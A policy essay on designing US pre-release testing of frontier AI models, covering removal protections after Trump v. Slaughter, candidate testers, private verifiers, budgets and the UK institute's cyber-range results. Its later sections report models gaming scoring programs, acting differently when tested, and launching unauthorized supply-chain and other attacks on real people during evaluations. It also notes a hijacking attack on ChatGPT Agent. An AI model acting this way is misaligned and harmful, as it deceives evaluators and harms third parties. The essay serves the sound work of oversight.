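For 90 years, Congress's standard way to shield an agency from the President was to put several commissioners in charge and let the President dismiss them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision ended the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal without cause and overruled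 *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld it.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers the Court counted as executive: issuing rules for private parties, judging cases inside the agency, and suing in the government's name. Dozens of other commissions do these things, so the President can probably now remove their members at will too.

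On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". An AI agency has no such tradition. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Court otherwise declined to say how far its holding extends.

That leaves a few openings for a protected AI tester, all of them uncertain:

- **A body that only measures.** The Court said that not every office Congress creates necessarily carries executive power. A body that tested C5 and published the result, while someone else decided what to do about it, would have a better case for protection than the FTC did. But if the law forces Corvane to hand over its model, a court might see that as executing a mandate against a private party.
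- **A head of lower rank.** The Court did not settle whether the President can directly fire "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints and supervises. It had twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain officers of this kind, in cases almost a century apart.
- **Procedure.** Congress can still require Senate approval of the head, a minimum number of members present for a decision, or more than a bare majority to make one. The Congressional Research Service says the Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies.

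The staff below the head may also be easier to fire than before. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad". She noted that it made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. A tester who reports a bad result for a favored company may depend on those protections.

Publishing test results is probably the best protection left. A President can fire the official who reports a 4.6% failure rate but cannot take back a figure that is already public. Congress could require the tester to publish the main results of every test within, say, ten days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The requirement would have to be in the statute, because an agency that publishes voluntarily could later decide to stop.

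### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Who appoints and can dismiss the head | Who pays | What secrets it can see | Whom it might favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President | Congress | Classified material, with clearances; company secrets, where developers agree | The White House, and developers whose cooperation it needs |
| New Commerce office (July text of the FRONTIER Act) | The Commerce Secretary, with no Senate vote | Congress, plus limited fees | Classified material, with clearances; the reports that developers must file | The White House |
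| Energy Department laboratories | The President appoints the Energy Secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the Secretary; contractors employ most laboratory directors | Congress | Nuclear weapons secrets and much else | Developers whose models the laboratories use |
| Independent commission | The President, with the Senate's consent; dismissal probably now at will | Congress or fees | Whatever the law provides | The President's party, and perhaps the industry |
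| IVOs | Their own boards; the government can revoke a license | Developers | Company secrets; classified material only with difficulty | Their clients |

#### CAISI

Unlike any new body, CAISI has already evaluated American and Chinese models. But its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to presidential advisers Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two advisers to co-manage the center six months earlier. Reuters also used a new name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence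 (CAISSI), though the old one remains in common use.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI staff were answering to the White House, and that by November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A law could fix the vacancy and require publication, but it could not easily restore the working distance from the White House that CAISI had as a small unit inside a standards agency.

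DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June House draft of the act would have written CAISI into law and had the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. The draft would also have moved the center out of NIST, with good reason. Companies share information with NIST partly because it is not a regulator, so keeping a testing body with real power over launches there could damage the rest of NIST's work. But the new agency would have to build its own reputation for neutrality.

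#### A new office in Commerce

The July text of the FRONTIER Act dropped CAISI and gave the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill creates in one line of its definitions. The under secretary would license every IVO and read the companies' unredacted reports but, unlike the department's other under secretaries, would not need the Senate's consent.

A Senate hearing would let the public learn whether a nominee had worked for a developer or planned to. But an official whom the Secretary alone appoints resembles those whose removal the Court has let Congress restrict. The July text provides for neither Senate scrutiny nor protection from removal.

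The Under Secretary would also be starting from nothing, with 180 days to write most of the rules. Part of that time would go to finding office space and hiring lawyers.

#### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put testing in the Department of Energy, which has large computers, guarded buildings and thousands of scientists with security clearances. The department is also the natural tester for nuclear weapons risks. If C5 answered a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, someone at the department's Los Alamos or Livermore laboratories could check the answer in minutes, while most testers elsewhere could not legally know whether it was right.

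The laboratories know less about how criminals get past a chatbot's filters. The department is also a customer of the industry. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. A laboratory that relies on a company's model for research may be reluctant to fail that model.

The Energy Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress decided in 1974 that one body could not do both well, and moved regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To avoid a similar conflict if it tested AI models, the Energy Department would need to keep the people who test the models separate from the people who buy them.

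Another option is to split the work by type of danger. The laboratories could handle nuclear questions while CAISI or its successor does the rest. The government has already begun to divide the field this way. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary program under the National Security Agency to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities. But with the work split, a developer would deal with several agencies before each launch, and someone would have to combine their findings.

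#### An independent commission

A commission was once the obvious choice for a tester that should not answer to the President, but after *Slaughter* it offers much less independence. Even if the President can fire members for dissenting, a commission still has some value because members of both parties would see the evidence and a dissenter could publish an objection.

A voting rule that requires bipartisan agreement can let a President disable the federal tester. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to issue a finding, so that at least one member from the minority party must agree. If the President fires the two minority members and leaves their seats empty, the commission cannot issue findings. Every launch in the country then stops if the law bars release without a finding. If the law instead lets a launch go ahead when the tester misses its deadline, the President has stopped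 federal testing without amending the statute.

Among the government candidates, a stronger CAISI looks like the best choice for most tests. The commission has lost its main advantage, and the new office would repeat work that CAISI has already done. This judgment assumes that the people who did that work stay at CAISI.

### Private verifiers under license

Supporters of IVOs want to move the testing outside government. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that she and colleagues at Fathom developed the IVO idea a decade ago.

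The best-known version for frontier models comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom. It would work like this:

1. The government authorizes and oversees several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking them.
2. A developer chooses whether to join, and which body to join.
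3. The body verifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
4. In exchange, the developer gets protection from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation for harm) over what customers do with its models.

The protection covers misuse by users but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, because Ball mainly wants to prevent physical harm and loss of property. Ball argues that models change too often to oversee one at a time, so the bodies would oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. Under this plan, Corvane would not have to argue five times a year about whether an update to C5 counts as a new product.

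Ball prefers several competing bodies to one federal regulator because nobody yet knows which approach works. Hadfield makes a similar case against simply paying CAISI to run the tests. She argues that good tests don't exist yet, and that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed market, in her view, would bring in investment and talent.

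She is right that the science is young, but that is a reason to fund research, and a private market may not fund the right kind. AI companies would be less likely to hire an IVO that spent $20 million on a test that found twice as many faults, unless the government made other IVOs use the test too.

#### The offer of protection from lawsuits

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored in 2025, would have put a version of this bargain into law, but a committee held the bill back. The state attorney general would have licensed the private bodies, and developers that met their standards would have been protected from tort claims over harmful use.

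Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, raised several objections to it in The Dispatch. One is that the shield attracts developers only if lawsuits are a serious and unpredictable threat, so the plan works best while liability law stays bad, and its supporters lose a reason to improve that law. Another is that many people who run AI companies say their next model could transform the world, and someone who believes that may not care much about a lawsuit five years later.

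He also worries that governments would stop learning about AI if private bodies did the monitoring. Only governments can step in during an emergency, and they would do so badly without experts of their own.

The shield could also leave victims uncompensated. If a criminal used C5 to do $300 million of damage to a hospital chain, the chain could sue only the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. The chain would bear the loss even if a better filter would have stopped the attack.

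The June draft made verification mandatory for the most powerful models, so it did not need to offer a reward for joining. Hadfield supports mandatory verification for catastrophic risks, which she considers too serious for a voluntary system. Making verification mandatory answers Leicht's first two objections but not the third, because an agency that only licenses other testers could still lose touch with the technology.

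#### Competing for the firms they judge

In a discussion of Illinois's audit law, Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, says the main conflict of interest is that the AI company picks and pays its auditor. Auditors therefore compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and he expects a race to the bottom.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to choose a lenient IVO could be. Suppose a strict IVO fails 30% of models on the first try, a lenient one fails 5%, and each charges $10 million a year. If a failure delays a launch by three months, as it did for C5, and each month of delay costs Corvane $200 million, a failure costs it $600 million. Choosing the lenient firm then saves Corvane an expected $150 million, or 15 times the fee. Its executives may make that choice because they sincerely think the strict firm is unreasonable.

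The small number of customers makes this worse. Perhaps five companies would have to hire an IVO under the FRONTIER Act's top tier. If three IVOs split these clients, losing one could cost an IVO half its income.

Leicht, like many others, cites credit ratings as a warning against letting companies choose and pay their own testers. The banks that packaged American home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment was one cause, but the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. AI testers that all use the same attacks could likewise all miss the same problems.

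Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator, which, for a random half of the factories, assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

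The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most, and pollution from a chimney is much easier to measure than the strength of C5's filters. Still, it suggests that private auditors can be honest if the audited company doesn't choose them. A federal law could copy the design. Developers would pay into a fund, the government would assign each one an IVO for two or three years, and federal testers would repeat a random sample of each IVO's tests.

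Both the June draft and the July text require rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Having the government assign IVOs would go further than disclosing who pays them. It would also remove the choice of verifier that Ball and Hadfield rely on to improve the tests, although IVOs could still compete for assignments on the quality of their methods.

The government can also punish a bad IVO by revoking its license. This threat is somewhat weaker in a market of only three IVOs, because the agency would have to find new verifiers for that IVO's clients quickly.

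#### Limits on handing power to private bodies

The Constitution restricts what Congress can delegate to an IVO. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, including their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. In 2025 the Court relied on the same distinction to uphold a telephone subsidy program in which a private company does the calculations and the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

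A federal appeals court applied this limit to FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, in November 2024. It ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

An IVO can therefore test C5 and recommend keeping it off the market, but a government official must have the final say. The July text follows this pattern by having an IVO report any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Commerce Secretary. This weakens one of the main arguments for IVOs, that they keep politics out of the decision, because the President can fire the official who can overrule the IVO. Sexton makes this criticism of the current proposals, and because of the constitutional rule, better drafting probably can't fully remove the problem.

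Private verifiers would still make interference harder to hide. If the law required IVOs to publish their findings, the public could see when a Secretary ignored a finding.

IVOs would find it harder than a federal agency to work with classified information. A federal tester may learn from intelligence officers which methods foreign hackers are currently using and try them on C5. To do the same, a private firm would need cleared staff, secure rooms, and the trust of the agencies that own the secrets. For this reason alone, the government would probably have to run some of the tests itself.

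### The White House's SI Force

The executive branch has started a version of outside verification without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force had 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

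The task force has an accord with the leading developers. On December 3, its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies must hire external safety auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, names six of the companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

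The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting the news site Semafor. A company that missed the deadline would break no law, but it could displease the White House, which is a serious risk after the Fable 5 directive.

Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor for something this new. A company that already has outside assessors, as OpenAI does, can name them. Others could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model and still meet the deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favored accredited auditors.

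American accounting regulation offers a solution. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The audited companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, and audit firms can't choose a more lenient inspector. An AI agency could inspect IVOs in the same way.

ARI and its coalition partners had already argued in September that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want audits to be mandatory and independent. The law does not require the accord's audits, and as far as the public terms show, the audits are not independent of the company that pays. They could still be useful as a trial, because by mid-2027 six companies will have some experience of what auditors ask for and how long the work takes, and Congress could ask them to share it.

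### Money, staff and the testing load

CAISI had a budget of about $15 million in 2026, according to a think tank's May study cited by Sexton. If an employee costs $300,000 a year with benefits and office space, that pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year and let the agency pay technical experts more than the normal federal maximum of just under $200,000. The July text of the FRONTIER Act included neither provision.

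The UK AI Security Institute is a rough guide to the staff and money a serious testing body needs. By 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year. It tests models through voluntary agreements and does not decide whether they are released.

If five leading companies each released about four frontier models a year, an American tester would have about 20 to test. The rate of four a year is an estimate based on the recent pace at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable 5 in June. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on the market by June, and Irwin reported the launch of GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

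The other figures in this estimate are assumptions:

| Task | Number a year | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test before release | 20 | 8 | 6 | 960 |
| Second test after a failure | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Test before important internal use | 15 | 4 | 4 | 240 |
| Total | 45 | | | 1,440 |

At 45 working weeks a year, this takes 32 people. Testers also need time to develop new attacks, because old ones go out of date. If that takes half their time, the agency needs 64 technical staff, and perhaps 100 people in total once it has hired managers, lawyers and security officers. The staff would cost $30 million. If each test used $1 million of computing, the total would reach $75 million, or five times CAISI's budget.

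Computing is the least certain part of the estimate. If it costs $200,000 a test, the total falls to $39 million, still more than twice what CAISI has. The $100 million in the June draft therefore looks about right, with some room for research and for a year in which six or seven companies reach the frontier. Having IVOs run the first tests would reduce the cost, but the agency would still need skilled people to license them and repeat some of their work. Sexton argues that both approaches depend on a properly funded CAISI.

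The workload in some months would also be well above the yearly average. If the 20 six-week tests were spread evenly, the agency would have two or three going at once, but companies watch one another and often launch close together. Four launches in one month would occupy all 32 people on testing duty and leave nobody for a second test. The agency could borrow staff from the Energy Department's laboratories in busy months, or keep a few IVOs on contract.

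#### Appropriations or fees

Funding from Congress keeps the tester from depending on developers, but it can lapse. The federal government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025. If testing were compulsory, a shutdown that stopped it would either keep new frontier models off the market or let them go on sale untested.

Fees on developers would keep the testers at work. To raise $75 million from 20 releases, the agency would charge $3.75 million per release, which is small next to the $200 million that a month's delay could cost Corvane in the earlier example. But a charge per release gives developers a reason to combine updates into fewer, larger ones, and gives the agency a reason to want more launches. An annual levy on every large developer, in proportion to its revenue, would avoid both problems, and Corvane would owe the same amount whether C5 passed or failed.

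Even with a levy, testers' career prospects remain a source of conflicts of interest. A tester on a federal salary could earn several times as much at the company whose model is being tested, and may hesitate to antagonize it. Congress could bar testers from working for any developer they have tested until a year or two after they leave the agency. A longer ban would protect the results better but make hiring harder, and an agency that needs 64 testers can't risk deterring many candidates.

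## Carrying out the federal tests

Even a well-staffed testing team can examine only what the developer provides. Before testers attack C5, the agency and Corvane must agree on which version the testers get, how much of its inner workings they can see, which company results they receive, and how each side protects its secrets.

### The handover

The C5 that customers use includes the weights, the filters, the system prompt (standing instructions that Corvane gives the model) and the tools the model can use. A change to any of them can change a test result, so the agency should record all four. For the weights, Corvane can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. The agency records the hash before the test and compares it with the hash of the model that goes on sale. Someone has to check the hash on Corvane's servers, because a company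 could report the hash of one file and run another.

The kind of access determines what testers can find.

| What the testers get | What they can find out | Main risk for Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, as a customer has it | Whether an outsider can get past the filters | Small |
| A version without safeguards | What C5 can do for someone who does get past them | A thief could use it at once |
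| Filter scores for each request | How close a failed attack came to working | Leaks would show attackers how the filters work |
| Red team results, alerts and incident reports | What the company already knew, and what it never tested | Loss of trade secrets, or embarrassment |
| The weights | Whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards | Theft of the whole product |

Ordinary use was enough to find the 46 successful attacks on C5's filters in month 9, but it would not have shown that C5 can complete 31 of 100 practice break-ins. The filters would have blocked most of the break-ins, and the testers couldn't have told whether a failure was due to the filters or to a lack of ability.

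The testers also need Corvane's own results, but preferably after the first day. People who start from a list of 300 attacks tend to write variations on them. Half the team could write its attacks before reading anything from the company, while the other half looks for weak assumptions in the safety case. The first group would be more likely to think of splitting a request across conversations, and the second to notice that Corvane's argument assumed one account per attacker.

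Federal employees who leak a company's confidential information already risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. The agency also has secrets to protect from the company. When testers use C5 through Corvane's servers, Corvane logs every request. Its engineers could block those exact requests, and C5 could then pass a second test without being much safer. Any classified attack method the testers used would also end up on a private company's computers. The agreement could bar Corvane from reading the logs until the testers finish their report. For classified tests, C5 would have to run on secure, government-controlled computers, so Corvane would have to let a copy of its most valuable file leave its network.

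The government can sometimes share its expertise without revealing secrets. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology is becoming dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which caught about 95% of the dangerous requests in a test on a few hundred invented ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations are messier, so the filter probably does somewhat worse in use.

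### The current terms

CAISI tests unreleased models only when their developers let it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. If CAISI asks for two more weeks of testing or a version of the model without safeguards, the developer can refuse, and the public may never learn of the refusal.

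Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second channel. It works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop benchmarks for deciding which models are "covered", as Roll Call (2026) reported. The benchmarks are classified and the NSA runs them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).
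2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. A developer can ask about a model that it is still building, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the agencies may choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

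An earlier plan included a 90-day review, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. In the C5 example, the failed test, the repair and the second test took three months, so a 30-day window would have covered only the failed test.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to the analysis on Mondaq, participation will still likely be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, advises developers to examine closely how much access they are giving and what protects them during the window. It adds that the government may ask trusted partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation.

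This still falls short of the second phase of the two-phase approach. The order's benchmarks determine which models qualify for a review, but no public part of the order sets a limit that models must meet. The NSA is also an awkward choice of tester because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If C5 found an unknown flaw in widely used software during a review, the agency's defenders would want to warn its maker, while the agency's hackers might prefer to keep the flaw for themselves.

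#### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to write a framework for the reviews. On August 3 the White House said it had finished. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. The White House also would not say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

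CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Despite the agreement, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. No public version appears to have come out by early December.

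Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact practice attacks could train its model and filters on them. But publishing the rules on company secrets, the deadline for a report, or what officials do after a bad result wouldn't help an attacker. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether two competitors face the same test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October, argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", and the same argument applies to a government test that outsiders can't inspect.

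### What CAISI has published

CAISI's predecessor published the results of two tests of unreleased American models in late 2024, both done with the British institute now called the AI Security Institute. The first test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second covered OpenAI's o1. In the American part of the second test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The two institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

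CAISI's most useful known finding came in 2025, when its testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer systems that the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. A second tester is useful for catching serious flaws like these, which the company had missed but could fix quickly once it knew about them.

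Most of CAISI's later published results on particular models seem to concern Chinese ones, such as its DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The British institute also found that other recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These comparisons help officials who worry about competition with China, but they don't help an American customer judge whether a new American model is safe enough to sell. CAISI has published little on that question since 2024.

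### A test for cyberattack

The best recent example of a government test comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, describes how three OpenAI models did on the institute's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into, planning the attack and recovering from its mistakes.

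#### The task

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months.

In earlier ranges, the designers deliberately left a weak route for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. This makes a success more convincing, because the model can't simply have found a route left for it. It also makes a failure harder to interpret, since the designers can't be sure that a way in exists. An agency that wants to show that a model lacks an ability should therefore keep using some ranges with a known solution.

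#### The help given to the model

The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and gave the models no human help, internet access or login credentials. A tester also has to decide how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write during a test. On The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps, the AI Security Institute let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens.

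#### Repeated runs

Models do not perform identically each time, so one run shows little. These are the Zero Energy results:

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence that it can reliably beat this particular network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all 12 times only about one time in 20. Some headlines cited its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took nearly three times as long.

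At the median cost per run, the 23 successful runs would have cost about $7,000 in total. If six engineers at $300,000 a year spent five months building the range, their time alone cost $750,000. The Astra models beat the range the first time the institute used it. An American agency should expect to spend far more on building new tests than on running them, at least for cyberattacks.

#### Scoring

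The simplest score is whether the model reached the goal, but partial scores can also show how close it came. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full break-in in The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, but it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Testers also have to read the records of each run to check whether the model broke into the network or reached the goal through a flaw in the scoring program. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Equipment can also fail. When an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, the institute rightly left that run out of the count and disclosed it.

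#### The report and the setup error

A useful report describes the test's limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a good account of the ones the British institute listed. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the models could have avoided detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

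The institute also misconfigured the network, so the models could reach more of it at the start than planned, as though an attacker had already got inside the company. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they get into one. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

The error affects the institute's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI applies that rating if a model can, among other things, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that begins inside the network skips part of the first step. Real criminals, however, often begin with a stolen password. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges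 before. The rating still looks justified, with some doubt about the first step of the attack.

A published result can also help people who have no part in the release decision. After this one, Britain's cyber security agency told organizations to expose less to the internet and advised technical staff to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

#### Turning the safeguards back on

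GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its 12 successes with its safeguards off, so they show what it can do for someone who gets past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them. The federal test of C5 would need to measure both. Testers would first run C5 without filters on a range like Zero Energy. They would then switch the filters on and make the 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack. Only the second result would count toward the 2% limit, but the first would show how much harm each successful attempt could do.

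Neither half covers attacks that a model makes without its user asking for them. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Corvane could get a perfect score on the filter test and still have this problem.

### How a test can go wrong

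#### Too little time

The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on November 17. Twelve consecutive runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days, so the institute must have run several at once. Human experts can't speed up their work this way. If the experts had found a serious weakness on the last day, OpenAI would have had only four days to fix it before publishing the documentation, while Corvane needed a month to rebuild C5's filters.

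A short time limit on each run can hide an ability. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures, because the median run took 42.6 hours. A law should give the agency a minimum testing period, let it extend that period for a stated reason, and cap the total length so that the agency can't delay a launch indefinitely.

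#### Weak efforts to draw out ability

A model can fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, few tools or too little computing. The AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the field seems to be improving. Its February 2026 estimate of that pace used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is one fortieth of the limit it set for the strongest models on The Last Ones. The institute also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so Sol's failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

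The choice of test matters too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a private security firm's report from September, measured the model on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, but solved none of the "Elite" ones. A reader of that report alone could have concluded that well-defended targets were still beyond it. The same model then solved the hardened British network in every completed run. The two results don't contradict each other, because finding a flaw in one product and finding a path through a whole network are different tasks. But an agency that used only one of the tests would have had a misleading picture. (The model also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so human estimates of difficulty are not a reliable guide to what a model will find hard.)

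The agency should base its testing budget on what a serious attacker would spend. A criminal group that hopes to steal $5 million would not give up after spending $200 on computing. If C5 fails at a task with generous tools and a $10,000 budget, that is meaningful evidence that it can't do the task.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

#### A version that nobody sells

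The tested version of GPT-6.2 Astra differed slightly from the product OpenAI launched. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI told The Guardian it had added tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. These changes make little difference to a test run with the safeguards off, but they would make the result of a test of the safeguards themselves almost useless.

Updating a model can also change its test results. When the British institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, so the improvement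 was probably real. If the agency had cleared the older version and the company had sold the newer one, the test would have understated the risk.

One remedy is to freeze the product when the federal phase begins. Corvane could still make urgent repairs, but it would have to report each one, and the agency would rerun whichever tests the repair might affect. The agency should also buy an ordinary customer account after the launch and repeat some of its attacks without telling Corvane.

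#### Repeating the company's own tests

An agency that is short of time may just rerun the developer's tests. Suppose that 200 of the agency's 1,000 attempts on C5 in month 9 used the splitting trick, and 38 of them (19%) worked. Of the other 800 attempts, 8 worked, or 1%, the same rate Corvane's red team had found. If the agency had repeated only the company's kind of attack, it would have confirmed the 1% and passed a product that fails 19% of the time against a trick anyone might discover.

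Repeating a small number of tests is worthwhile because it catches false or careless reporting. The agency could rerun a random tenth of the company's tests and spend the rest of its time on new ones. If its results differed from the company's figures, the agency could check more.

#### Harm from the test itself

Government testers, like companies, can lose control of a model. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident. On October 1, it described the security changes it had made to its testing systems and the work that remained.

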